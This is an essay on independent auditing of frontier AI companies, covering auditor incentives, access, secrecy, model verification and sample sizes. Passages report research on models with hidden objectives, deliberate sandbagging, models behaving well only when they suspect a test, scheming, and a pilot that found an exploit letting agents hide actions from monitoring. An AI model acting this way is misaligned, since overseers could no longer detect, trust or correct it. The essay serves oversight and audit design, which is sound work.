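Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. With five developers and a handful of qualified auditors, each specialising in different risks, the result of a lottery would be largely predictable. A new auditor also needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where getting to know a client is expensive.

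They caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the checks might have begun to collude with the auditors. The trial tested all four parts together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay helped.

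### Enron and the oversight board

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

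In Gujarat the conflict of interest came from the audit fee. Enron's auditor also had other business with the company to protect, and an AI auditor's other business could easily be worth more than the audit. A consulting firm that helps hundreds of customers install a developer's models could lose a lot of work by reporting that those models are unsafe.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

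Congress did not change the basic arrangement, however, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any market that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

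Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be a nonprofit, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The PCAOB had decades of accounting practice to build on, but experts haven't yet agreed on what a good test for a looped model is. The AI body could therefore catch an auditor who skipped a required step, but it would have more trouble with one who chose a weak test for such a model.

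### Comparing the remedies

Each of the proposed remedies removes one source of pressure on an auditor.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company's ability to shop for a lenient auditor | There must be enough qualified auditors to draw from |
| Common fund | Payment by the audited company | Companies may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Refusing payment | Payment by the audited company | The auditor needs donors, and still needs access |
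| Ban on equity | A personal stake in the company's value | Former employees may be unable to sell their shares |
| Cooling-off period | The prospect of a job at the company next month | The auditor loses people with recent knowledge |
| Several auditors at once | Dependence on one auditor's judgement | Their work may not overlap enough to compare |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors | A qualified auditor can still be lenient |
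| Oversight of auditors | The expectation that nobody will check the work | The overseer needs standards and the power to punish |

Accrediting auditors may not be enough to prevent false reports. Gujarat already required certification before the trial, and certified auditors still produced all those false passes. Accreditation rules are the easiest for an industry to accept, because each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

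Duflo and colleagues also explain why the other remedies depend on each other. If an auditor gets higher pay but nobody checks the readings, the plant can buy a false report with a side payment. If someone checks the readings but the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency. If the plant can't choose the auditor but the fee is too low to cover the work, the auditor will skimp on it.

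A common fund would be the easiest way to change who pays for AI audits. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending $60 billion a year, that is

0.0005 × $60 billion = $30 million.

Five such companies would contribute $150 million a year, about twice METR's recent commitments. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it. That is practical because the Forum already has a smaller safety fund, but its members are the companies that need auditing. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can leave. A legal duty to contribute would prevent that and stop competitors from saving money by staying out.

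Refusing payment works only for an organisation with generous donors, and donors have interests too. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank that Miles Brundage founded, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. It has also taken money from an insurer that would benefit from wider auditing, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. AVERI develops policy and standards and doesn't intend to conduct audits, so its conflict of interest is milder than METR's would be.

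Owning shares in one AI company can give an auditor a conflict of interest when auditing another. Someone who left Anthropic with shares, for example, could benefit from a damaging report about OpenAI if it helped Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares right away. A strict ban on auditors holding such shares would therefore exclude some of them through no choice of their own.

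Several auditors help most when at least two of them answer the same question. OpenAI has chosen four outside assessors, but each examines a different subject. If Apollo Research misses something about whether training encouraged subversion, Transluce is unlikely to find it while reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's work, which would be a cheaper version of the Gujarat checks.

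### The minimum conditions of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators, more than 100 people signed an open letter on what such arrangements need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies may not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
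2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The company should let them speak directly to its board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive information.
4. The company may not retaliate over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they publish such findings.
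5. Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and should be able to speak to staff one on one.

Applied strictly, the first condition would probably rule out Accenture at Anthropic, depending on how much other business counts as "significant". It would still allow direct payment. A company could pay an evaluator a flat fee regardless of the findings and then hire someone else the next year. The fourth condition is meant to address this, but it leaves open who would provide the long-term funding.

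The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. People from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Vals AI also signed in a personal capacity, though their employers stand to get more work if companies agree. That interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and some of these employers would find them hard to meet. SecureBio, for example, reportedly needs Anthropic's permission to publish the narrower reviews it does there.

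The letter has no legal force. The signatories want conditions like theirs standardised and enforced, and they point to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, as an example. Until someone standardises and enforces such conditions, a company that finds them inconvenient can choose an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

### A small pool of experts

Strict independence disqualifies many of the people who could do the job, which is the strongest practical objection to it. Those who best understand how a frontier model computes have usually built one. Suppose 100 people outside the companies could judge a claim about serial depth. If 50 of them left a developer in the past two years and 20 of the others own shares in one, a two-year cooling-off period and a ban on equity would leave 30 people for the whole industry.

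Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR had to compete for talent directly with the AI companies, whose pay was "skyrocketing". A cooling-off period would make recruitment even harder, because researchers who joined an auditor couldn't quickly return to much higher pay at an AI company.

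Brundage replies that one person doesn't need all the skills. He told Kahn that an audit could use a "dream team" with people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. This would work for much of the audit, since tasks such as checking who approved a release take no knowledge of neural networks. But the team still needs someone who can tell whether a developer's description of its architecture is complete, and adding people with other skills doesn't increase the number who can do that.

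The pool of auditors can also grow. METR recently hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and made several contractors permanent staff. New graduates have fewer ties to the AI companies, but they have never worked on a frontier training run and need time to learn. Better tools would let the same number of people do more auditing. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it.

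Another option is to exclude people only from the audits where their conflict is serious. A former Google engineer with no shares could examine OpenAI. If no such person is available, the auditor could use a recent OpenAI employee as a technical adviser, disclose the connection, and have someone else make the final judgement. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

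There is much less reason to be flexible about the auditor's income than about its staff's past employers, because a common fund can replace a developer's fee, but an engineer's ten years of experience can't be replaced quickly. If an audit regime has to compromise, it makes more sense to allow a former employee of the developer on the team than to let the developer choose and pay the team.

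## What the auditor must see, and how secrets are kept

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid can miss important facts if it sees only what customers see. Full access is impractical because a frontier developer has more code, logs and messages than any team could read, and risky because some of that material would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A better approach is to take a specific statement by the company and work out what evidence could show it to be false.

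### Starting from a claim

Apollo Research proposed this approach on 30 September 2026 in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*. The auditor tries to verify or refute each of a developer's safety claims and reports the results publicly. A day later Apollo applied the idea to scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer, and set out four claims that it thinks every safety case must make.

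Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI also covers four claims, as quoted by thezvi: training did not incentivise subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An auditor can't determine from the finished model what its training rewarded, so checking the training claim requires the training data, the model's attempts and the scores they received. Checking the claim about internal use requires the company's monitoring records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement-learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

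If the company withholds the rewards when asked for them, the auditor can report that it could not confirm the training claim. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

The approach is weak because a company can make claims that are easy to confirm. Brundage and colleagues give the example of "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without learning anything useful. They would therefore also judge companies against outside standards. An auditor also needs some freedom to investigate unexpected findings. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so Apollo may not be able to investigate a problem in another model.

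OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, it writes that the most useful reports state which claim the test was designed to check and share the evidence that the result is valid.

### A worked example: the depth of Astra

Pachocki's statement that the serial depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is a good claim to practise on, because it contains a number. Only greater depth would give a model more room for hidden reasoning, so the half of the claim to check is

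depth(*M*) ÷ depth(GPT-4) ≤ 2, for every current frontier model *M*.

The auditor would first need OpenAI to state whether it counts layers or elementary operations, which models are "current" and "frontier", and which version of GPT-4 it means. If OpenAI's list of models leaves out a deeper one that only employees use, the claim could be true of every model on the list and still mislead people.

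The invented model from earlier stores 80 layers and runs 40 of them in a loop. If the loop runs *r* times, the model's depth is 40 + 40*r* layers. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers, also an invented figure. With three passes, the new model is 160 layers deep, 1.6 times the depth of GPT-4. The ratio is exactly 2.0 with four passes and 2.4 with five, so whether the claim is true depends on one number in a settings file.

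| Evidence | What it establishes | What a developer could hide by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Model configuration (the file of settings) | The intended number of layers and passes | A higher number of passes |
| Source code | How results flow between layers, passes and tokens | A route that carries hidden results from one token to the next |
| Traced computation | What the model did on particular inputs | Extra passes on hard questions, or settings that change while the model runs |
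| Reference model (GPT-4's configuration and code) | The number to divide by | A GPT-4 that was shallower than the company implies |

The configuration is the quickest thing to read, but only the code shows whether the loop can carry hidden results from one token to the next, which would make a count of 160 far too low. The code, though, may let the number of passes vary, for instance by running the loop until the model's numbers nearly stop changing.

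A trace settles that question for the runs the auditor observes. Software records each operation and the earlier results it used, and the auditor looks for the longest chain of dependent operations. The auditor should choose the inputs and include long, hard problems at the highest reasoning setting, since a developer could otherwise demonstrate the model on questions that need few passes. The auditor must also confirm that customers get the same model. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures to compare the audited model's answers with those of the deployed one.

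Without the reference model, the auditor knows one depth but can't calculate the ratio. Even with both models, the calculator that Google DeepMind released isn't enough to prove the ratio, because it gives only an upper limit on each model's depth. Suppose it gives 23,000 operations for Astra and 12,000 for GPT-4, a ratio of 1.9. If a more careful count brings GPT-4 down to 10,000 and leaves Astra unchanged, the ratio is 2.3 and the claim fails. To prove the claim, the auditor needs an upper limit for Astra and a lower limit for GPT-4. The auditor probably can't get a true lower limit, so in practice they would compare the two programs as OpenAI's engineers wrote them and say so in the report.

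The auditor doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights for any of this. OpenAI's staff could operate the computers during the trace while the auditor watches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already lists source code and checkpoints as things its assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. But none of the four assessments it announced in November covers depth.

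### The kinds of access

An auditor with query-only access, often called black-box access, sends text to the model and reads the replies, as a customer does. This can reveal dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour, but only if the auditor asks the right question and the model doesn't refuse or underperform. Better versions include several checkpoints and a variant that rarely refuses, because a refusal to discuss pathogens doesn't show what the model could say about them.

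Slightly deeper access adds the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token and the model's unedited chain of thought. With the probabilities, an auditor can notice when a model that wrote a harmless answer nearly gave a dangerous one. Any test of monitorability needs the chain of thought.

An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that the layers compute while processing a particular text. The auditor can also train the model further, to see whether a supposedly missing ability quickly appears, or change the activations during a run. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without saying so in the chain of thought. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its responses to queries will be falsely reassuring. An auditor with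 white-box access could try to suppress the suspicion and then repeat the test.

Finally, some evidence lies outside the model. Brundage and colleagues list training logs, records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails, signed statements by managers, interviews with staff, casual conversations, and attendance at meetings. Even full access to Astra's weights would not show whether someone at OpenAI had objected to its design, or what answer that person got.

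Interviews with employees are particularly useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." She also complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Messages written before anyone expected an audit are often more candid than interviews. They also contain much private and irrelevant material, so an auditor could reasonably accept a keyword search instead of full access, provided the auditor chooses the terms.

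In October METR said that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. Such access is a sensible default for an open-ended investigation, where nobody knows in advance which file will matter, but checking the depth claim requires much less.

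### Experiments on access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives the best-known evidence that deeper access helps. The researchers trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It began to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

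None of the teams knew about the aim or the training. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed to find the aim.

This is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access, and it might have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. If they succeeded mainly because of the data, a company could let auditors search its training data and keep the weights secret.

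A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues, had a more discouraging result. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Methods that used only queries failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training the models on a correct demonstration, which requires deeper access, restored hidden abilities. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still could not be sure which models were underperforming deliberately.

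Redwood Research has published an argument that auditing games are only weak evidence that current alignment tests are reliable. One reason for caution is that an aim planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. This is a good reason not to conclude that white-box auditors will catch a scheming model. It weakens the comparison between teams less, because all four were looking for the same planted aim.

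Some evidence also comes from a real company. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review had no comparison team with query-only access, but it is hard to see how querying a model would have exposed a flaw in the software monitoring it.

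The timing of access may matter as much as its depth. In an earlier post on assessing whole training runs, Apollo Research argues that scheming may be much easier to detect partway through training than in the final checkpoint, though it says it is very uncertain about this. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, it wrote that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor who first sees a model two weeks before release has missed the period when such incidents happen, and deeper access to the finished model can't make up for that.

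### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues are meant to indicate this.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with probabilities and chain of thought, and with some filters switched off | Most of what the company states | Possible already |
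| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; weights of all models, training data, any decision, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
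| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, surprise visits by several teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, or has broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These amounts are small for companies that spend tens of billions on computers, so cost is a poor excuse for refusing an audit.

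At AAL-1, an auditor asking about Astra's depth might get a signed statement giving a number. At AAL-2, the auditor could read the configuration and code, trace some runs, and check that the audited model matches the one customers use. That would settle the claim for any named model unless the company was committing fraud. AAL-3 would be needed to rule out a deeper model that the company had not mentioned.

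AAL-3 isn't feasible yet, in large part because the auditor must rule out unmentioned models. That means accounting for the company's computing power to show that no large training run is missing from the records. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 97% of their time over a month. The missing 3% could be idle time and repairs, or 3,000 chips running a secret project for the whole month. Brundage and colleagues describe such accounting as technically challenging. AAL-3 would also need logs that nobody can secretly rewrite and software that automatically detects undisclosed training. It calls for accredited auditors on multiyear engagements, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself.

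At AAL-4 the auditor can't trust even the company's logs or chips. The hardware would have to produce records that its owner can't forge, and auditors would take apart samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision this level for uses such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. Their dates for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

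The scale describes a whole audit, so it is imprecise about single claims. An expert with two days and the source code could be more certain about a model's depth than a team that spent six months interviewing managers. It would help if auditors stated both the overall level and, for each finding, what they had seen for themselves and what they had accepted from the company.

### Why companies want secrecy

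Companies have good reasons to limit access, and the most serious is the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Each extra person or laptop with access gives a thief another way in. Someone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters, and OpenAI could not get the weights back.

Companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. Even an honest auditor who has seen one company's loop can't forget its design when advising another on its safety case, and there are so few qualified auditors that the same people are likely to work at several companies.

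Access to a model variant that rarely refuses requests, or to a description of an unpatched flaw in a monitoring system, would help someone planning an attack. Privacy laws also protect users' conversations, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain material.

These arguments are much stronger for some items than for others. The weights of a frontier model deserve extraordinary protection. There is less reason to hide the number of passes in a loop, at least from an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If that number leaked, rivals might save some experiments, but they would still need the data, the training methods and the computers. Companies also have an incentive to call embarrassing information sensitive, so the person who decides what counts as secret should not be someone the finding would embarrass.

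### Letting auditors in safely

Since the auditor needs the information only for certain purposes, a company can often control how the auditor uses it instead of withholding it. The simplest method is to have the auditor read it on site. In the pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two outside researchers, who worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. This makes it hard to copy files, though an auditor can still remember a design. However, the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. An auditor could reduce this problem by asking for whole folders, or for logs of its activity to go to a separate office in the company.

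The auditor can also split its team. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", people who see the confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict. In an audit of Astra, two engineers could read the architecture and pass on only its verified depth. Their colleagues would use that number to judge whether OpenAI's safety argument holds, without learning how the loop works. Apollo Research has a similar rule of sharing all sensitive information with as few people as is practical.

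Splitting information among auditors can hide problems, because many appear only when someone puts two facts together. For example, a model may have a loop whose number of passes can change, while an old safety test was run with the lowest number. If one auditor knows about the passes and another knows about the test, neither may notice the problem. At least one senior member of the team should therefore see everything relevant to a given claim.

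A more technical method is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects data even while the computer is working on it. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test questions, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor never gets the weights, and the developer can't train its next model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using PySyft software on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in production. Enclaves suit a fixed test better than an investigation, because an auditor who spots something odd will want to investigate further, and the enclave permits only what both sides agreed to beforehand.

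Companies also need confidence in the auditor's own security. In February 2026 METR described its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Information about an unreleased model goes only to the researchers who work on it, and other METR staff can't see the model's answers. The researchers refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know what it is, and call the developer "playful-panda lab". METR's computers run only approved programs, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices.

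METR trains new staff with mock questioning and warns them about less obvious leaks. A calendar entry shown on the display outside a meeting room can reveal the meeting. An employee's bets on a public forecasting site may reveal inside knowledge. Saying "we don't have access to that model" is also a leak, because a later refusal to answer would then imply that METR does have access. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them. These precautions can't eliminate leaks, but they are a good response to much of the argument that outsiders are inherently careless with secrets.

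### Stating a bound in place of the design

An auditor may know far more than it can publish. One solution is a bounded statement, which gives a limit that the auditor has verified and leaves out the details behind it. For Astra, the auditor could write:

> We read the source code of both models and traced 200 runs that we selected. Astra's serial depth between readable tokens, counted in elementary operations, was less than twice GPT-4's at every setting available to customers. We did not examine models used only inside the company.

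A competitor would learn little from this statement, since it doesn't give the number of layers or even confirm that a loop exists. But a reader would learn the unit, the method, the settings covered and the main gap, none of which Pachocki's post gave. METR's early 2026 finding about serial reasoning was close to this kind of statement, since it gave the public some information about four companies' secret designs without describing any of them.

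A bound is enough when the safety argument depends only on the limit. If monitors can cope with any model up to twice GPT-4's depth, nobody needs to know whether Astra reaches 1.3 or 1.9 times that depth. Bounds can also show that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing power, or that a monitor missed fewer than 2% of planted attacks. The auditor should fix the limits before looking at the results. A company that could choose the limit afterwards would pick one it had already met, and a long series of ever narrower limits would eventually reveal the exact figure.

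A bound may be true but too loose to be useful. A model could have "less than 100 times GPT-4's depth" and still do most of its reasoning out of sight. A bound on one quantity can also hide a change in another, such as how much computation the model does at each step.

Bounds are also a poor way to report causes. To judge OpenAI's view that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, other researchers would want to know which models OpenAI compared and how else those models differed. The auditor could publish how the comparison was designed, perhaps with the models' names removed. If it published only its conclusion, readers would have to rely on its judgement about a question on which experts disagree.

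Bounds work least well when outsiders have to act on the information. If a new architecture lets hidden results pass from token to token, outside researchers need to know enough about it to build tests, and other companies' monitors may have the same blind spot. The pilot at OpenAI raised a related problem, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. Keeping an exploit out of the public version protects users until the company has fixed it. After that, other developers with similar monitoring systems would benefit from the details, so the auditor and the company should agree before the audit begins on a date for releasing them.

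## Testing what a change did

An auditor with all the access it asked for can still test the wrong model, because the copy on its machine may differ from the one customers use. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the two match before comparing the new version with the old one.

### Confirming that the model is the right one

The cheapest check is to compare file hashes, which takes minutes and costs almost nothing. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. The auditor hashes the weights on the test machine, and the company's deployment software hashes the weights that its production servers load. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

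Two systems with identical weights can still differ, because the number of passes through a loop may be set in a separate file. The auditor should also hash the settings, the program that runs the model, the system prompt and the filters. But hashes don't show which files a server used for a particular customer's request, so the auditor has to trust the deployment records for that.

To check the live service itself, the auditor can compare its answers with those of the audited copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and counts for every pair of answers to a prompt how many positions have the same token. The test then combines three averages:

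distance = (agreement among the copy's answers) + (agreement among the service's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the copy's answers and the service's)

If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose that answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To check whether chance could produce a 4, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

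With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It could usually detect further training after only 42 steps. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test can't show why a service differs, and a badly implemented setting can look the same as a cheaper model.

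Later methods make it practical to monitor a service continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, which turned up 37 suspected changes. Nobody could confirm most of them, and two providers declined to give details when asked. That method needs token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. An auditor could keep such a monitor running after an audit to learn when a finding may have gone out of date.

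All of these methods work better against a careless provider than a dishonest one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat. The provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically, or recognise the test prompts and send those to the right model. The auditor can make this harder by writing secret prompts, including some long, difficult problems, and sending them through ordinary customer accounts.

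Attested hardware doesn't depend on the company's honesty in the same way. A chip with a secure enclave hashes the program and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor who knows the correct hashes can then confirm remotely which model ran. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the auditor must instead trust the chip maker's keys and software, and that the attestation works only on particular GPUs. Attestation is also hard to do at scale. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that running safety tests on an 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave on ordinary processors cost 21.7 times as much as on a GPU and was about 100 times slower. GPUs have enclaves too, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, such as frontier training runs.

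The strongest guarantee comes from a cryptographic proof. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and a program later proves that those exact weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. These proofs used to be impractically slow. They are now faster, though still expensive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one proof with an older system on a 7-billion-parameter model. By November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reported proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents.

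Sable has two limitations that matter for auditing a frontier company. First, its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. The whole-number version's most likely token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions. Unless the company serves that version to customers, the proof doesn't cover the model they use. Second, the proofs leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models.

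Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and the company has run it on a 400-billion-parameter model, but it uses a whole-number version of the model and by default each proof checks only one token. Song proposes to prove the computation that companies actually run by checking random samples of it. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. The proposal is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has demonstrated most of it only on small models.

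| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two files are identical | Which file answered a customer | Almost nothing |
| Comparison of answers | The service resembles the audited copy on the test prompts | Occasional substitution, and behaviour on other prompts | Under $1 per service in 2024 |
| Attested hardware | A chip loaded a particular program and weights | Flaws in the chip or dishonesty by its maker | About 22 times the GPU cost, in a trial on ordinary processors |
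| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Whether other customers got the same model | 41 to 50 times the running time, for a model of 32 billion parameters |

For now, an auditor who works inside the company should use hashes and compare answers. Together these take very few resources and would catch most mistakes. Once proofs work on the models that companies actually serve, they will be more useful to outsiders the company won't let in.

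### Comparing the old and new versions

The auditor gives both versions of the model the same tasks, tools, filters and number of attempts, and alternates between the versions so that a fault in the test software affects both. Where possible, the auditor should score the model's actions, such as deleting a file, because scores based on the chain of thought make a version that is harder to monitor look better than it is.

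With a loop, "the same" could mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of computation. Suppose the old model runs 80 layers once per token and the new one takes 160 steps. If both may write 10,000 tokens, the new model gets about twice as much computation, while with equal computation it can write only about half as much. Comparing the models at equal tokens is closer to what customers will experience, and comparing them at equal computation shows whether the loop is a better use of computing power. I would run both comparisons, because a company could otherwise choose the more flattering one.

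Next the auditor has to decide how many runs to do. If the old version misbehaves at a rate of *p*₁ and the auditor wants to detect a rise to *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 2% to 4%,

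*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

| Change in the rate of misbehaviour | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes about 20 times as many runs as detecting a doubling from 2%. For long tasks that take hours of computing time each, 23,500 runs may be impractical, and the auditor should say so in the report.

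Even if an auditor sees no failures, the model may still fail at a rate that matters. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 0.003, so after 1,000 clean runs the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs.

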